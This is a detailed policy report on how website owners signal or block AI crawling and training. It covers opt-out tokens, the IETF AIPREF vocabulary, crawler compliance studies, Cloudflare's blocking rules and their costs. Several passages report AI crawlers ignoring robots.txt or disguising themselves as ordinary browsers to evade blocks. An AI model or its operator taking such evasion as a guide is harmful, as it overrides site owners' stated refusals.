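
Since 2023, site owners have been able to limit Microsoft's use of their pages for AI with two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache. Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI signals on 1 March 2027, but as soon as it detects either of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it will disregard the old tags across the whole site. An owner who adds only the training token could therefore allow grounding on pages where the old tags had prevented it. From 15 December 2026, owners who still use the tags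 can use Microsoft's webmaster tools to record a temporary grounding preference, which will last until 30 September 2027.

OpenAI's promise is the least detailed. Its announcement, *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, describes the signal as voluntary and promises that existing crawler controls will stay in force. It does not explain which rule applies if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token. The announcement uses the phrase "foundational generative AI training", whereas AIPREF's definition covers any change to a generative model's parameters, including later fine-tuning on a small set of documents. OpenAI has promised implementation details, which should show whether it means something narrower. Anthropic's only public commitment on 30 October was Kelley's message to the mailing list, in which Kelley warned that support across the company's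 services would take time.

### A worked example

Suppose a news site wants to appear in search, refuses AI training on its articles, and is happy for anyone to train on its press releases, which it keeps under `/press/`. Its robots.txt could read:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ search=y, train-ai=y

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
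Allow: /press/
```

The first group lets every crawler fetch everything and states the preferences in AIPREF's form. The line for the press pages repeats `search=y` because a crawler applies only the line with the longest matching path. Otherwise, the site's search preference would be unknown for those pages. The second group states the training preference in Kelley's form, and the promises of 30 October concern only this group.

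Once all four companies support the token, they would treat the articles as follows:

| Company | Train generative models on the articles? | Use the articles to ground AI answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No | Not in the Gemini apps or Vertex AI, but yes in Search's AI features |
| Microsoft | No | Yes, including in the service it sells to other businesses |
| OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes |

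All four could train on the press releases. The articles would also stay in ordinary Google and Bing search results, as the owner wanted, but they would be excluded from Gemini too, which the owner did not request. To opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI search features, the owner has to use a separate setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. That setting does not affect training, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. To stop Copilot from using the articles, the owner has to mark the pages for Microsoft. For ChatGPT and Claude, the owner would again need rules for named crawlers.

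Until the companies switch the token on, this file refuses nothing in practice. GPTBot and ClaudeBot have no groups of their own, so they fall under the asterisk and may fetch every article for training. For now the site also needs the older kind of rule:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

These lines are worth keeping afterwards too, because they stop GPTBot and ClaudeBot from requesting the articles at all, which the token does not do. However, each of the old controls applies to only one company, so the Google-Extended entry has no effect on Microsoft.

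### Two other vocabularies

Site owners can already choose between several formats for a refusal. Cloudflare launched Content Signals in September 2025, and Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes it as a proprietary extension of robots.txt. Its three labels, `search`, `ai-input` and `ai-train`, look much like AIPREF's, but their definitions differ. *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025) defines training as training or fine-tuning any AI model, so a refusal would also cover the spam filter that AIPREF leaves out. The TDM Reservation Protocol, which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2022, is built around European copyright law. An owner sets `tdm-reservation` to 1 to reserve the right to text and data mining, and can add a link to a policy with contact details and licence terms, whereas AIPREF's vocabulary has no field for a price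 or a contact. The owner can write this in a header, in a page's HTML or in a separate file on the site. The reservation covers all mining without singling out generative AI, although the linked policy can grant permission for particular purposes.

### What obedience would not fix

All the signals in the example apply to a location, so they do not cover a reprint elsewhere, like the trail review on the hiking forum. The rule that one refusal is enough does not help, because it applies only to statements about the same asset. If a news agency sells a report to a hundred newspapers and ninety-nine refuse training, a developer can take the text from the hundredth and still obey every signal it encounters.

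Marks inside the file would travel with a copy. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, lists several for images, including a field for data mining permission and a declaration that can sit in the signed record of a picture's origin. It finds only patchy overlap between these marks and the other signals that sites use. Illyes and Thomson expect embedded preferences to be effective, but every format needs its own method, and plain text has no standard place for a mark, so someone who copies a paragraph from the news site leaves the refusal behind. Illyes and Thomson also mention a registry, a database that links a preference to the content itself and identifies who declared it. A developer could look up a reprint there wherever it appeared, but somebody would have to run the registry and check that people had the right to make their entries.

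A site's robots.txt file also covers work by its contributors, such as the photographs people post on Facebook. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt implies only that the server is its source. It may reflect the operator's wishes, other people's, or a mixture. When the site's and contributor's statements are combined, a photographer can embed a refusal in a photograph that holds even if the newspaper publishing it permits training, but cannot override the newspaper's refusal.

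A model cannot set aside part of its training data, so a preference about AI use has no effect on content the model has already learned from. If the news site allows training but writes `ai-use=n`, a chatbot can still answer from what it learned there, because the refusal applies only to content supplied as input. The vocabulary draft tentatively proposes that anyone distributing a model should pass on the preferences attached to its training material or indicate which uses are consistent with them. The group has not yet decided whether to keep this passage. For a model trained on billions of pages, a full record of preferences would be unwieldy, and a short statement consistent with all of them would have to be as strict as the strictest one.

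A new refusal also does not apply to copies that a crawler has already taken. Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, each copy is governed by the preference in the robots.txt file that was current when the crawler fetched the page. A change takes effect only after the crawler has fetched the new file and then fetched the page again. If a crawler copied an article on 20 February and the news site refuses training on 1 March, the February copy keeps its old status until the crawler returns, and a developer who prefers the old status has a reason not to send it. If the owner responds by disallowing the crawler altogether, the old status becomes permanent, because a crawler that complies will never fetch the page again.

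## Whether crawlers obey, and who writes the refusal

Most training crawlers run by large AI companies obey robots.txt, at least when they visit under their own names. Programs that fetch pages for a chatbot's users obey it less often, and many scrapers never read the file.

### Crawlers that give their names

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues set up two small websites in September 2024, linked to them from their own pages, and recorded visitors for six months. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with a wildcard rule, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but crawled anyway. ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to open pages for people chatting with ChatGPT, visited once without fetching the file.

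In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) replaced the robots.txt file of a busy Duke University website every two weeks between January and March 2025. They started with a permissive version, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, then confined them to one directory, and finally disallowed the whole site. Eight crawlers, including Googlebot, kept their access throughout. Under the full ban, crawlers could still request robots.txt, so the researchers measured each crawler's compliance as the share of its requests that were for that file.

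| Crawler | Two test sites, Liu and colleagues | Compliance with the full ban, Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Obeyed | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Obeyed | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Obeyed | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Obeyed when prompted, but not on its one unprompted visit | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | Did not visit | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Obeyed | 4% |
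| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Disobeyed | 3% |

The disagreement over Applebot may come from the wording of the files. Apple tells site owners that Applebot follows Googlebot's rules when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. The Duke file named Googlebot and let it in, so Applebot may have been following the rules as Apple reads them.

Across all the crawlers at Duke, compliance averaged 62% for the 30-second delay and 26% for the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers obey strict rules less often than lenient ones. However, the comparison makes the lenient rule look more effective than it was, because many crawlers already left 30 seconds between requests before the rule was introduced. The 26% also combines very different programs. Compliance with the full ban was 77% among AI training crawlers and 1% among headless browsers, which run without a screen and often serve scrapers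 that don't identify themselves.

Even a crawler that follows robots.txt may be slow to detect a new refusal. On three other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers read the file at least once in every week of the study. If the owner of the trail site adds a rule, some of these programs could still be using the old version a week later.

A low share of requests for robots.txt is not evidence that crawlers disobey it, because a crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages in full compliance. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the newest traffic figures, which come from ScalePost, a company that sells AI-visibility services. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15% of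 those requests were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests for the file, or nearly 1,000 a day for each property if there were slightly more than 50.

### Fetchers that act for a user

When a hiker asks a chatbot to open a review of a ridge path, the program that fetches the page acts for one person, much as a browser does. Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to such programs. According to *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* by Cui, Zha and colleagues, Perplexity stated openly that its user-triggered fetcher does not follow the file, while OpenAI told site owners that they could use the file to disallow its fetcher, ChatGPT-User.

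Three tests of ChatGPT-User gave results that seem to conflict. It obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues sent it to their sites in November 2024, and it complied fully with the ban on the whole Duke site. But when Duke's robots.txt allowed only a single directory, 13% of its requests kept to the rule, about the same as before the rule existed. Cui and colleagues then put a page in a disallowed directory on their own server and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. On 28 March 2025, the server logged ChatGPT-User requesting robots.txt and the forbidden page in the same second. Perhaps ChatGPT-User obeyed only bans that covered a whole site, which would fit all three results. But nobody set out to test that, and the last result rests on a single logged visit.

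Crawlers run by smaller developers obeyed robots.txt much less often. Some apps in ChatGPT's app store fetched pages through their developers' own crawlers. Liu and colleagues examined the top 5,000 apps and found 23 such crawlers. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one read and obeyed it.

Some fetchers don't give a name that a site owner could list in robots.txt. To find them, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed each visiting program different invented facts. One program might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked 18 chatbots about Alice. If a chatbot consistently gave the details shown to one program, that program had probably supplied its text. Many of the chatbots relied on fetchers that present themselves as ordinary browsers,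 and some switched between several browser identities.

### After the page has been fetched

Chatbots can also get a site's content without any crawler disobeying the site. Some chatbots repeated invented facts that the test sites had shown only to search engines' crawlers. If the trail site admits search crawlers and refuses every AI fetcher, a chatbot can still get the ridge path review from a search engine's index. Seiden and colleagues found that once an index held a page, changing robots.txt or even taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of chatbots' answers.

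This makes another test by Cui and colleagues hard to interpret. In May 2024 they asked ChatGPT about current prices and rankings on five sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User. It answered between 36% and 60% of the questions correctly, depending on the site. The researchers counted this as a violation, but the answers could equally have come from an index.

Training is even harder to observe. Cui and colleagues looked for traces of it by testing whether models had memorised text from 14 sites that disallowed AI crawlers. They chose sentences that Google could find in only one place, gave each model one sentence and asked for the next. Out of 1,796 sentences, Gemini 1.0 Pro closely reproduced 112, Claude 3 Haiku 95 and GPT-4o mini 65. These counts may be too high, because the prompts included the words of the missing sentence.

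Even if the models had memorised all those sentences, that would not prove that a crawler had disobeyed. The sentences all dated from before 10 May 2023, and OpenAI announced GPTBot only that August and Google announced Google-Extended in September. The companies could have copied the text before the sites had any way to refuse these crawlers by name, or obtained it from someone else.

Developers can also get pages from sites that bar their crawlers through Common Crawl, whose public archive many of them train on. In April 2024, 1,583 sites barred GPTBot completely but gave Common Crawl's CCBot unrestricted access. Cui and colleagues also examined 108 sites whose written terms forbid AI training, and found pages from 75 of them in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. Abu-Fadel reports criticism of the October 2026 promises from Paul Bannister of the publisher-services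 company Raptive, who points out that the four companies have not promised to stop using Common Crawl or buying from third-party scrapers.

### Who writes the refusal

In late summer 2026, thousands of Czech online shops began refusing AI training within a few weeks of each other because Shoptet, the e-commerce platform that writes their robots.txt files, had added a line to its template. The default setting allows search, disallows training and doesn't specify whether AI answers may use the shops' content. Merchants can change it.

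For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3,445,751 reachable sites in the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains in October 2026 and compared their files with the templates of known platforms. Of these sites, 45,837 refused AI training, and the rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech refusals, 71% of the Slovak ones, and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries. Without Shoptet's template, the largest source of Czech refusals, the country's rate would drop to 0.84%.

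Site owners rarely change their platform's default setting for AI crawlers. On platforms that refuse crawlers by default, between 60% and 95% of sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners have to switch it on.

These shares are biased, and Lawenda measured the bias for Slovakia. He took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which seldom records a site that blocks its crawler, so the lists miss many owners who refuse most broadly. In a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry, 4.30% of reachable sites refused, compared with 2.94% on his Slovak list, and defaults accounted for only 30% of the refusals. Files that matched no template and no other site's file made up 47%. Some of those are not the owner's work either, since 43% of such files on the five lists appeared to be software-generated.

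A refusal in robots.txt is therefore weak evidence that the owner considered whether to refuse crawlers. A merchant may have read Shoptet's setting and agreed with it, or may never have opened the settings page. The line in robots.txt is the same in either case, and nobody has surveyed the merchants. If developers could ignore default refusals, they would also override every owner who saw the setting and kept it because they agreed with it.

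The absence of a robots.txt refusal is also poor evidence of consent. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of those artists said they would probably use it. Most did not expect AI companies to respect it, and one asked why "a polite notice on a website" would stop companies that copyright had not stopped.

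Many artists could not have written a refusal anyway. The researchers examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three-quarters ran on eight hosting services. Of these services, only Wix let customers edit robots.txt, and only in its paid version. None of the artists who had that version edited the file. Squarespace offered a simple switch to refuse AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists it hosted had turned it on. Lawenda found that only 0.19% of Squarespace sites in his five countries used the switch, so people with a strong reason to refuse seem to look for a way to do it. Still, 17% is far below the three-quarters of artists surveyed who said they would refuse. Respondents were recruited through artists' own networks, which may have attracted the most worried, but lack of knowledge probably accounts for part of the gap.

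Some site owners try to block crawlers but write the rule incorrectly. Cui and colleagues found 74 robots.txt files that contained `Disallow: *` where the owner should have written `Disallow: /`. Common software treats the mistaken line as no restriction. Weather.com made this error in its rule for GPTBot.

### How many sites refuse

Refusals spread quickly once AI companies named their crawlers. In the best-known early count, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited the websites behind three AI training datasets. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in those datasets in April 2023. By April 2024, they covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

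Later counts depend heavily on which sites the researchers chose. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, covered the million most-visited sites in Google Chrome's data and a separate list of news outlets. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, sampled software and finance start-ups. Their company sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers.

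| Sites | Date | Share refusing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most visited | September 2025 | 25.2% disallow GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 1 million most visited | September 2025 | 10.6% disallow GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 3,668 news outlets | 2025 | 34.2% disallow GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 569 start-ups | October 2026 | 3.2% disallow a training crawler | Mehri and colleagues |
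| 3.4 million sites in five countries | October 2026 | 0.70% to 3.82%, depending on the country | Lawenda |

The 2026 studies looked at more ordinary sites, so their lower figures are not evidence that refusal is declining. Lawenda found that popular sites refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Start-ups want AI systems to find them, and only 0.5% of those in the sample disallowed an AI search crawler.

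Reliable news outlets refuse AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used an outside service's accuracy ratings and found that 55.4% of highly rated outlets disallowed GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings. Developers who obey robots.txt therefore lose a larger share of reliable reporting than of unreliable reporting.

### Why requests often work

The named training crawlers GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot obeyed signals not to take pages, though nothing physically prevented them from doing so. This counts against the first premise, that a signal has no force of its own. Neither experiment shows why they obeyed, but the pattern is consistent with operators worrying about their reputation and about being blocked. Any site owner can check a server log to see whether a named crawler has broken its operator's public promise, and can then block it by name.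 A scraper disguised as a browser is harder to block, and no such promise covers it. Bytespider was the only named crawler that disobeyed, and ByteDance had made no promise about it.

Law may also have played a part. When both experiments ended in March 2025, the companies were already facing copyright lawsuits, and European copyright law already recognised machine-readable refusals. The companies had not yet signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was published four months later.

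Licensing deals also provide some evidence that refusals matter. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had just licensed their content to OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. OpenAI would have had less reason to pay if it had been willing to ignore their robots.txt files, although the publishers could also have sued or blocked its crawler.

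If the requests work because violations are visible, the shared training opt-out of October 2026 is less likely to work. Crawlers may still fetch the pages, so server logs would look the same whether or not a company kept its promise, as they do with Google-Extended.

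## What blocking crawlers achieves and what it costs

A site owner who doesn't want to rely on a company's promise can block its crawler. When the crawler requests the ridge path review, the trail site's server, or a company that handles the server's traffic, sends back an error, a puzzle, a login form or a price instead of the page. These barriers use different evidence about who is asking, so they keep out different visitors.

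### What each barrier can tell apart

The simplest block identifies crawlers by the name they declare, which a scraper can fake. Checking the network address as well catches scrapers that falsely identify themselves as GPTBot, because OpenAI publishes the addresses that the real one uses. It still misses a scraper that claims to be a browser and uses an unfamiliar address. Cloudflare, in its principles for AI bots, calls the combination of name and address checks "flawed" but "better than nothing" until cryptographic methods become more widespread.

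A delivery network such as Cloudflare can look for crawlers that hide their names. Its servers sit between websites and their visitors, storing copies of pages and filtering out attacks. It can detect one visitor fetching pages from thousands of unrelated sites, which no single site could do, and it can check whether a supposed browser behaves like one. These checks give only a probability that the visitor is a crawler, so a stricter threshold blocks more scrapers but also turns away more people.

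A computational challenge makes the visitor's machine do some work before it gets the page. The server sends a random string, and a script has to find a number that, when combined with the string and run through a scrambling function called a hash, gives a result starting with, say, 20 binary zeros. The script can only find the number by trial and error, which takes about a million attempts on average, while the server can check the answer in one. Simple scrapers that don't run scripts fail, but other crawlers just need more processor time. If each page takes one second of it, a human visitor hardly notices. A crawler that wants a million pages needs 278 hours, which costs about ten dollars to rent. That won't deter an AI company, and people with old phones wait longest.

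Logins and paywalls separate account holders from everyone else, and they let the owner limit how many pages each account can open. But a program that uses a subscriber's login looks like the subscriber to the site. Casual readers who arrive from a search engine see a login or payment form instead of a review.

The owner can also charge crawlers for access. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to communicate, has long reserved status code 402 for "Payment Required". Cloudflare began testing a system that uses this code, called pay per crawl, on 1 July 2025, according to PPC Land. The server answers a crawler's request with code 402 and a price, and a crawler that accepts repeats the request with its agreement to pay. This separates crawlers that pay from those that don't, but only among crawlers the server can already recognise, because it cannot bill the others.

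Web Bot Auth, the IETF's work on cryptographic identification, lets servers verify who operates a crawler. The operator signs each request with a private key and publishes a matching public key that any server can use to check the signature. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid signature, whatever IP address it uses. Cloudflare argued for this kind of identification in its paper for the 2024 workshop, saying that people need privacy online while bots owe people transparency. The method identifies only crawlers whose operators choose to sign their requests.

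None of these barriers can detect how an operator will use the page. A signed request for the ridge path review looks the same whether the operator plans to index the review, train on it or use it in an answer. Cloudflare is testing a header that would let operators declare their intended use. Lee and Becker give the example `Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"`, in which "reference" means that the operator will index the page, quote excerpts and link back. But the declaration is a promise, like the ones companies make about robots.txt, and someone has to discover a breach before Cloudflare can punish it.

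### The case for blocking

A block takes effect at the crawler's next request, whatever country the crawler is run from, and no court has to rule first on whether the copying was lawful. It also saves the site the cost of serving the full page, which a training opt-out in robots.txt does not. Publishers evidently value these benefits. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only crawlers on an approved list.

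Blocking also gives a publisher something to sell. When Cloudflare made blocking the default in July 2025, Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, welcomed the change in Cloudflare's press release as opening the way to permission and partnership. Condé Nast had already licensed its content to OpenAI, so the new default can't have produced that deal. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found several newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, Bild and Le Monde, whose robots.txt files allow OpenAI's crawlers but block other well-known ones, and they attribute the exceptions to licensing agreements. It is hard to tell from this whether blocking helped to win the licences, because a publisher that has just sold access to one company also has a new reason to block the rest.

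Blocking crawlers gives a publisher more bargaining power when the AI developer can't find the same information elsewhere. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), a theoretical model of how AI search affects publishing, cites earlier research in which opt-outs did not reduce AI systems' general knowledge but did weaken their knowledge of specialised fields when major publishers opted out. This suggests that a medical publisher has more bargaining power than a hiking-trail site, unless the trail site has information that no other source has, such as the condition of a ridge path in November.

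Charging crawlers for each fetch has not become standard. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare abandoned it on 1 July 2026 in favour of paying publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer. Tying payment to use makes more sense when a crawler fetches a page once and a chatbot quotes it a thousand times. But a site's server can count only fetches, so someone with access to the AI system has to report which pages contributed to which answers. In July, Cloudflare also announced a tool that would let sites charge chosen visitors, human or automated, for pages and data, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*.

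### What happened to traffic

A site that blocks AI crawlers may lose some of its human readers. The most careful estimate is in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), which covers 30 large newspaper sites before May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews. Twenty-four of the sites blocked AI crawlers at some point, but in different weeks, so Zhao and Berman could compare the change in traffic at each of these sites with the change at sites that had not yet blocked crawlers or never did. They used three sources of traffic data and covered the first six weeks after blocking.

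| Traffic data | Estimated change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb, estimates of all visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, estimates of all visits | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, browsing by a panel of US households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore figure matters most, since a site that blocks bots will record fewer bot visits. It is about as large as the others, but its interval includes zero. PPC Land mentions a 23.1% loss of monthly visits from the same body of research, more than three times the estimate in the paper's April 2026 version.

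Zhao and Berman found no sign that the sites were already losing readers before they refused crawlers. They also assigned made-up refusal dates to the sites at random 50 times, and never got a fall as large as the real one. However, these sites refused crawlers through robots.txt, so the study measured the effect of a signal rather than a technical barrier. The estimated loss stopped being statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and there was no loss among news sites ranked 101st to 500th.

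The cause is also unclear. Zhao and Berman think chatbots less often mentioned the newspapers that refused crawlers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But a finished model keeps what it learned, so a refusal in robots.txt could not have removed a newspaper from ChatGPT within six weeks. It could have affected live retrieval, though Zhao and Berman note that AI products sent few visitors at that time. A large publisher should probably expect a modest loss at first. The study is a poor guide for the trail site, or for anyone deciding in late 2026, when answers with links send more visitors and refusing a grounding crawler could lose a site more visitors than refusing a training crawler.

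### Who else a barrier shuts out

The trail site's owner may block a historian while trying to block three AI companies. Fortune (2024) called Cloudflare's one-click block from the summer of 2024 useful but "a blunt instrument". In *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone*, Longpre expects logins, paywalls and tolls to also keep out many other useful crawlers, such as those that monitor web security.

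Cloudflare's rules show how this can happen without anyone intending it. Its network blocks unverified bots by default. Lee and Becker list eleven kinds of behaviour by which Cloudflare classifies bots, including search, price scraping and checking advertisements, but archiving and academic research are not among them. Bots that reproduce pages in full, as web archiving bots do, can't be verified, and the post makes no exception for archives. Cloudflare may well admit them in practice, but they would then depend on its discretion.

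There are more warnings about the harm to archives than measurements of it. In January 2026 Cloudflare reported that over two months Googlebot had reached about 1,800 times as many distinct pages as the Internet Archive's crawler, and 714 times as many as Common Crawl's. Blocking is only one possible reason, since both organisations have far smaller budgets than Google. The figures help to explain why archives are vulnerable. A site owner who blocks Googlebot loses most of the site's visitors and notices within days, but blocking an archive does the owner no harm, so an owner who does it by accident may never find out.

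A site that blocks Cloudflare's "agent" category also turns away people who use AI assistants to read the web, such as a blind hiker who asks an assistant to read aloud a review of a ridge path.

Barriers also affect competition between AI companies, because site owners block some companies' crawlers more than others. Among sites using Cloudflare's crawler-blocking tool between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many blocked GPTBot, ClaudeBot and similar crawlers as blocked Googlebot and BingBot. Cloudflare found that Googlebot crawled 1.76 times as many distinct pages as GPTBot and 167 times as many as PerplexityBot. *Google's AI Is Killing the Web. Now The Web Is Fighting Back* (Olson, 2026) reports that by August Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, put Google's lead over OpenAI at 3.2 times. If this figure measures the same thing as the earlier 1.76, the gap grew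 quickly while blocking spread, but Olson doesn't explain how the 3.2 was calculated.

A company that trained on the open web in 2022 keeps what its models learned. A start-up that arrives after the barriers have gone up must pay, do without, or disguise its crawler. Cloudflare accepts that the last of these is a real temptation: Lee and Becker write that Google's advantage gives new companies a reason to be evasive. Some established companies give in to it too. PPC Land recalls that Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots in 2025 after documenting undeclared crawlers that presented themselves as an ordinary browser. Each such discovery gives sites a reason to use stricter detection, which turns away more people and more small crawlers. (Whether getting around a barrier breaks the law is a separate matter.)

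### The deadline of 15 September 2026

Mixed-purpose crawlers are the hardest case for any barrier, and in 2026 Cloudflare tried to force their operators to change. On 1 July, Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September Cloudflare would apply to each crawler the strictest rule that matched any of its activities. Customers who had chosen to block training, including through the older one-click option, would therefore also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot unless they opted out of the change. On new sites, Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements but allow search. The company told Engadget that it hoped the operators would separate search from their other activities (*Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*).

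Cloudflare's threat to block Googlebot was risky for the owners of the websites it would have affected. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training, while fewer than 1% block search crawlers. Almost all the owners who would have lost Googlebot therefore wanted to keep it. The block might have removed a sixth of Cloudflare's sites from Google's index, and each of those sites would have lost its main source of visitors.

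Cloudflare softened the plan on 21 August. Lee, in *Say it once*, wrote that there was "more than one way to approach Transparency" and set four conditions under which a mixed-purpose crawler could keep its access to sites that refuse training:

- It has to respect a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
- Its operator has to let sites opt out of AI summaries.
- The operator has to show owners which of their pages were available for training, along with figures on their search results.
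- The operator has to demonstrate publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's ordinary search results.

Crawlers that did not meet the conditions would still be blocked. Lee also changed the defaults, so that new customers who said they earned money from advertisements would start with training disallowed. Everyone else would start with no restrictions, thirteen months after Cloudflare had made blocking the default. Press accounts lagged, and on 31 August Olson was still describing an ultimatum under which Google could lose access to millions of websites.

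When the day came, Googlebot kept its access. Cloudflare introduced an "Accountable" designation for mixed-purpose crawlers and presented the result as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, but Bing had yet to support one in robots.txt. According to Rijo, Cloudflare now turns customers' existing blocks on training into a robots.txt rule, which Bing plans to honour from early 2027.

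So for the crawlers that mattered most, a technical barrier became a preference signal. An owner who had chosen "block" in Cloudflare's settings now sends Google a request and trusts Google to comply. This strongly supports the premise that barriers are blunt, because the largest blocking company on the web had strong commercial reasons to make a block on Googlebot work and still could not find a version that its customers could accept.

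### Whether this is policy

Cloudflare presents all this as a service. Customers can choose and change their settings at any time, and they can switch to another provider. In its July post the company called customer choice "paramount". If blocking depended only on these choices, it would be an alternative to policy, with millions of owners each deciding about their own pages.

But few owners change a default, as Lawenda found on other platforms, so whoever sets Cloudflare's defaults decides which crawlers can access a large part of the web. The trail site's owner can change supplier, but the operator of a small search engine has to deal with Cloudflare whenever a site it wants to index uses it. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare defines the categories, judges which crawlers belong in them, carries out the penalty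 and runs a business handling payments between crawler operators and site owners. A public regulator with all these roles would face hard questions about conflicts of interest.

Cloudflare has made the same kind of criticism itself. In January 2026 it objected to a British plan that would have let Google run its own opt-outs, because Google would write the rules, operate the controls and decide what they covered. Cloudflare argued that only splitting Googlebot into separate crawlers would be effective. By September it had accepted a single Googlebot and an opt-out that Google operates. Cloudflare may have had good reasons for changing its position, but it did so through two blog posts, and the affected site owners and crawler operators had no formal part in the decision.

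The episode is better described as policy made by a company, and it had some of the advantages people claim for private rules. Cloudflare went from an announcement to a shared model with three of the world's largest technology companies in 76 days, a speed legislatures rarely match. When its first rule threatened to hurt the people it was supposed to protect, Cloudflare corrected the rule before it took effect, which legislatures also rarely do.

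It is harder to say how much Cloudflare's threat achieved by itself. Google-Extended, which dates from 2023, already covered most of the first condition. The second and fourth resemble what the British competition authority had ordered Google to do in June. Google told Olson that it would extend its new setting worldwide after testing it in the United Kingdom. Cloudflare added the third condition, a record of which pages were available for training, and PPC Land noted in August that no major operator provided one. Whether Google supplies that record is therefore the best test of what a private company's threat to block crawlers can add to a regulator's order.

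*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), a proposal to redesign the web around AI agents, accepts that blocking is a rational response to crawlers that send few visitors back, but calls it "a symptom of architectural failure, not a solution". Cloudflare's preferred fix is better identification. Montti (2026) reports in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that Google, Shopify and several browser makers backed PACT, Cloudflare's protocol for establishing trust in AI agents, in June 2026. Lee and Becker concede that a system built on trust may not reach beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". An open standard such as Web Bot Auth would let any crawler prove its identity, but Cloudflare and its customers would still decide which crawlers to admit, and the EFF fears that sites will block competitors and dissidents.

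## Whether a standards body can settle the dispute

The IETF makes rules more openly than Cloudflare, which changed its rules for mixed-purpose crawlers through two blog posts. The IETF's AI preferences group, AIPREF, has spent almost two years trying to agree on what a site owner can refuse. Its meeting records are the best available test of the premise that engineers have no mandate to divide value between publishers, AI companies and the public.

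### How the IETF decides

The IETF has no formal membership and does not decide by vote. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, submit a draft or speak at a meeting. The group's chairs judge when it has reached rough consensus, which means it has dealt with the serious objections, even if some people remain unpersuaded. They may poll a room to gauge opinion, but they have to confirm the result on the mailing list. When a document looks finished, the chairs issue a "last call" for objections. The wider IETF and its steering group then review the document before it can be published as a standard, which nobody is required to use.

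Because adoption is voluntary, some participants have more influence than others. Google can decline to implement a crawler standard it dislikes, which would leave the standard of little use to the trail site, but the site's owner can't stop a standard by objecting to it. Still, small site owners take part. Nate Hake, who runs a small travel blog, spoke at meetings and started two of the debates on the group's mailing list between August and October 2026.

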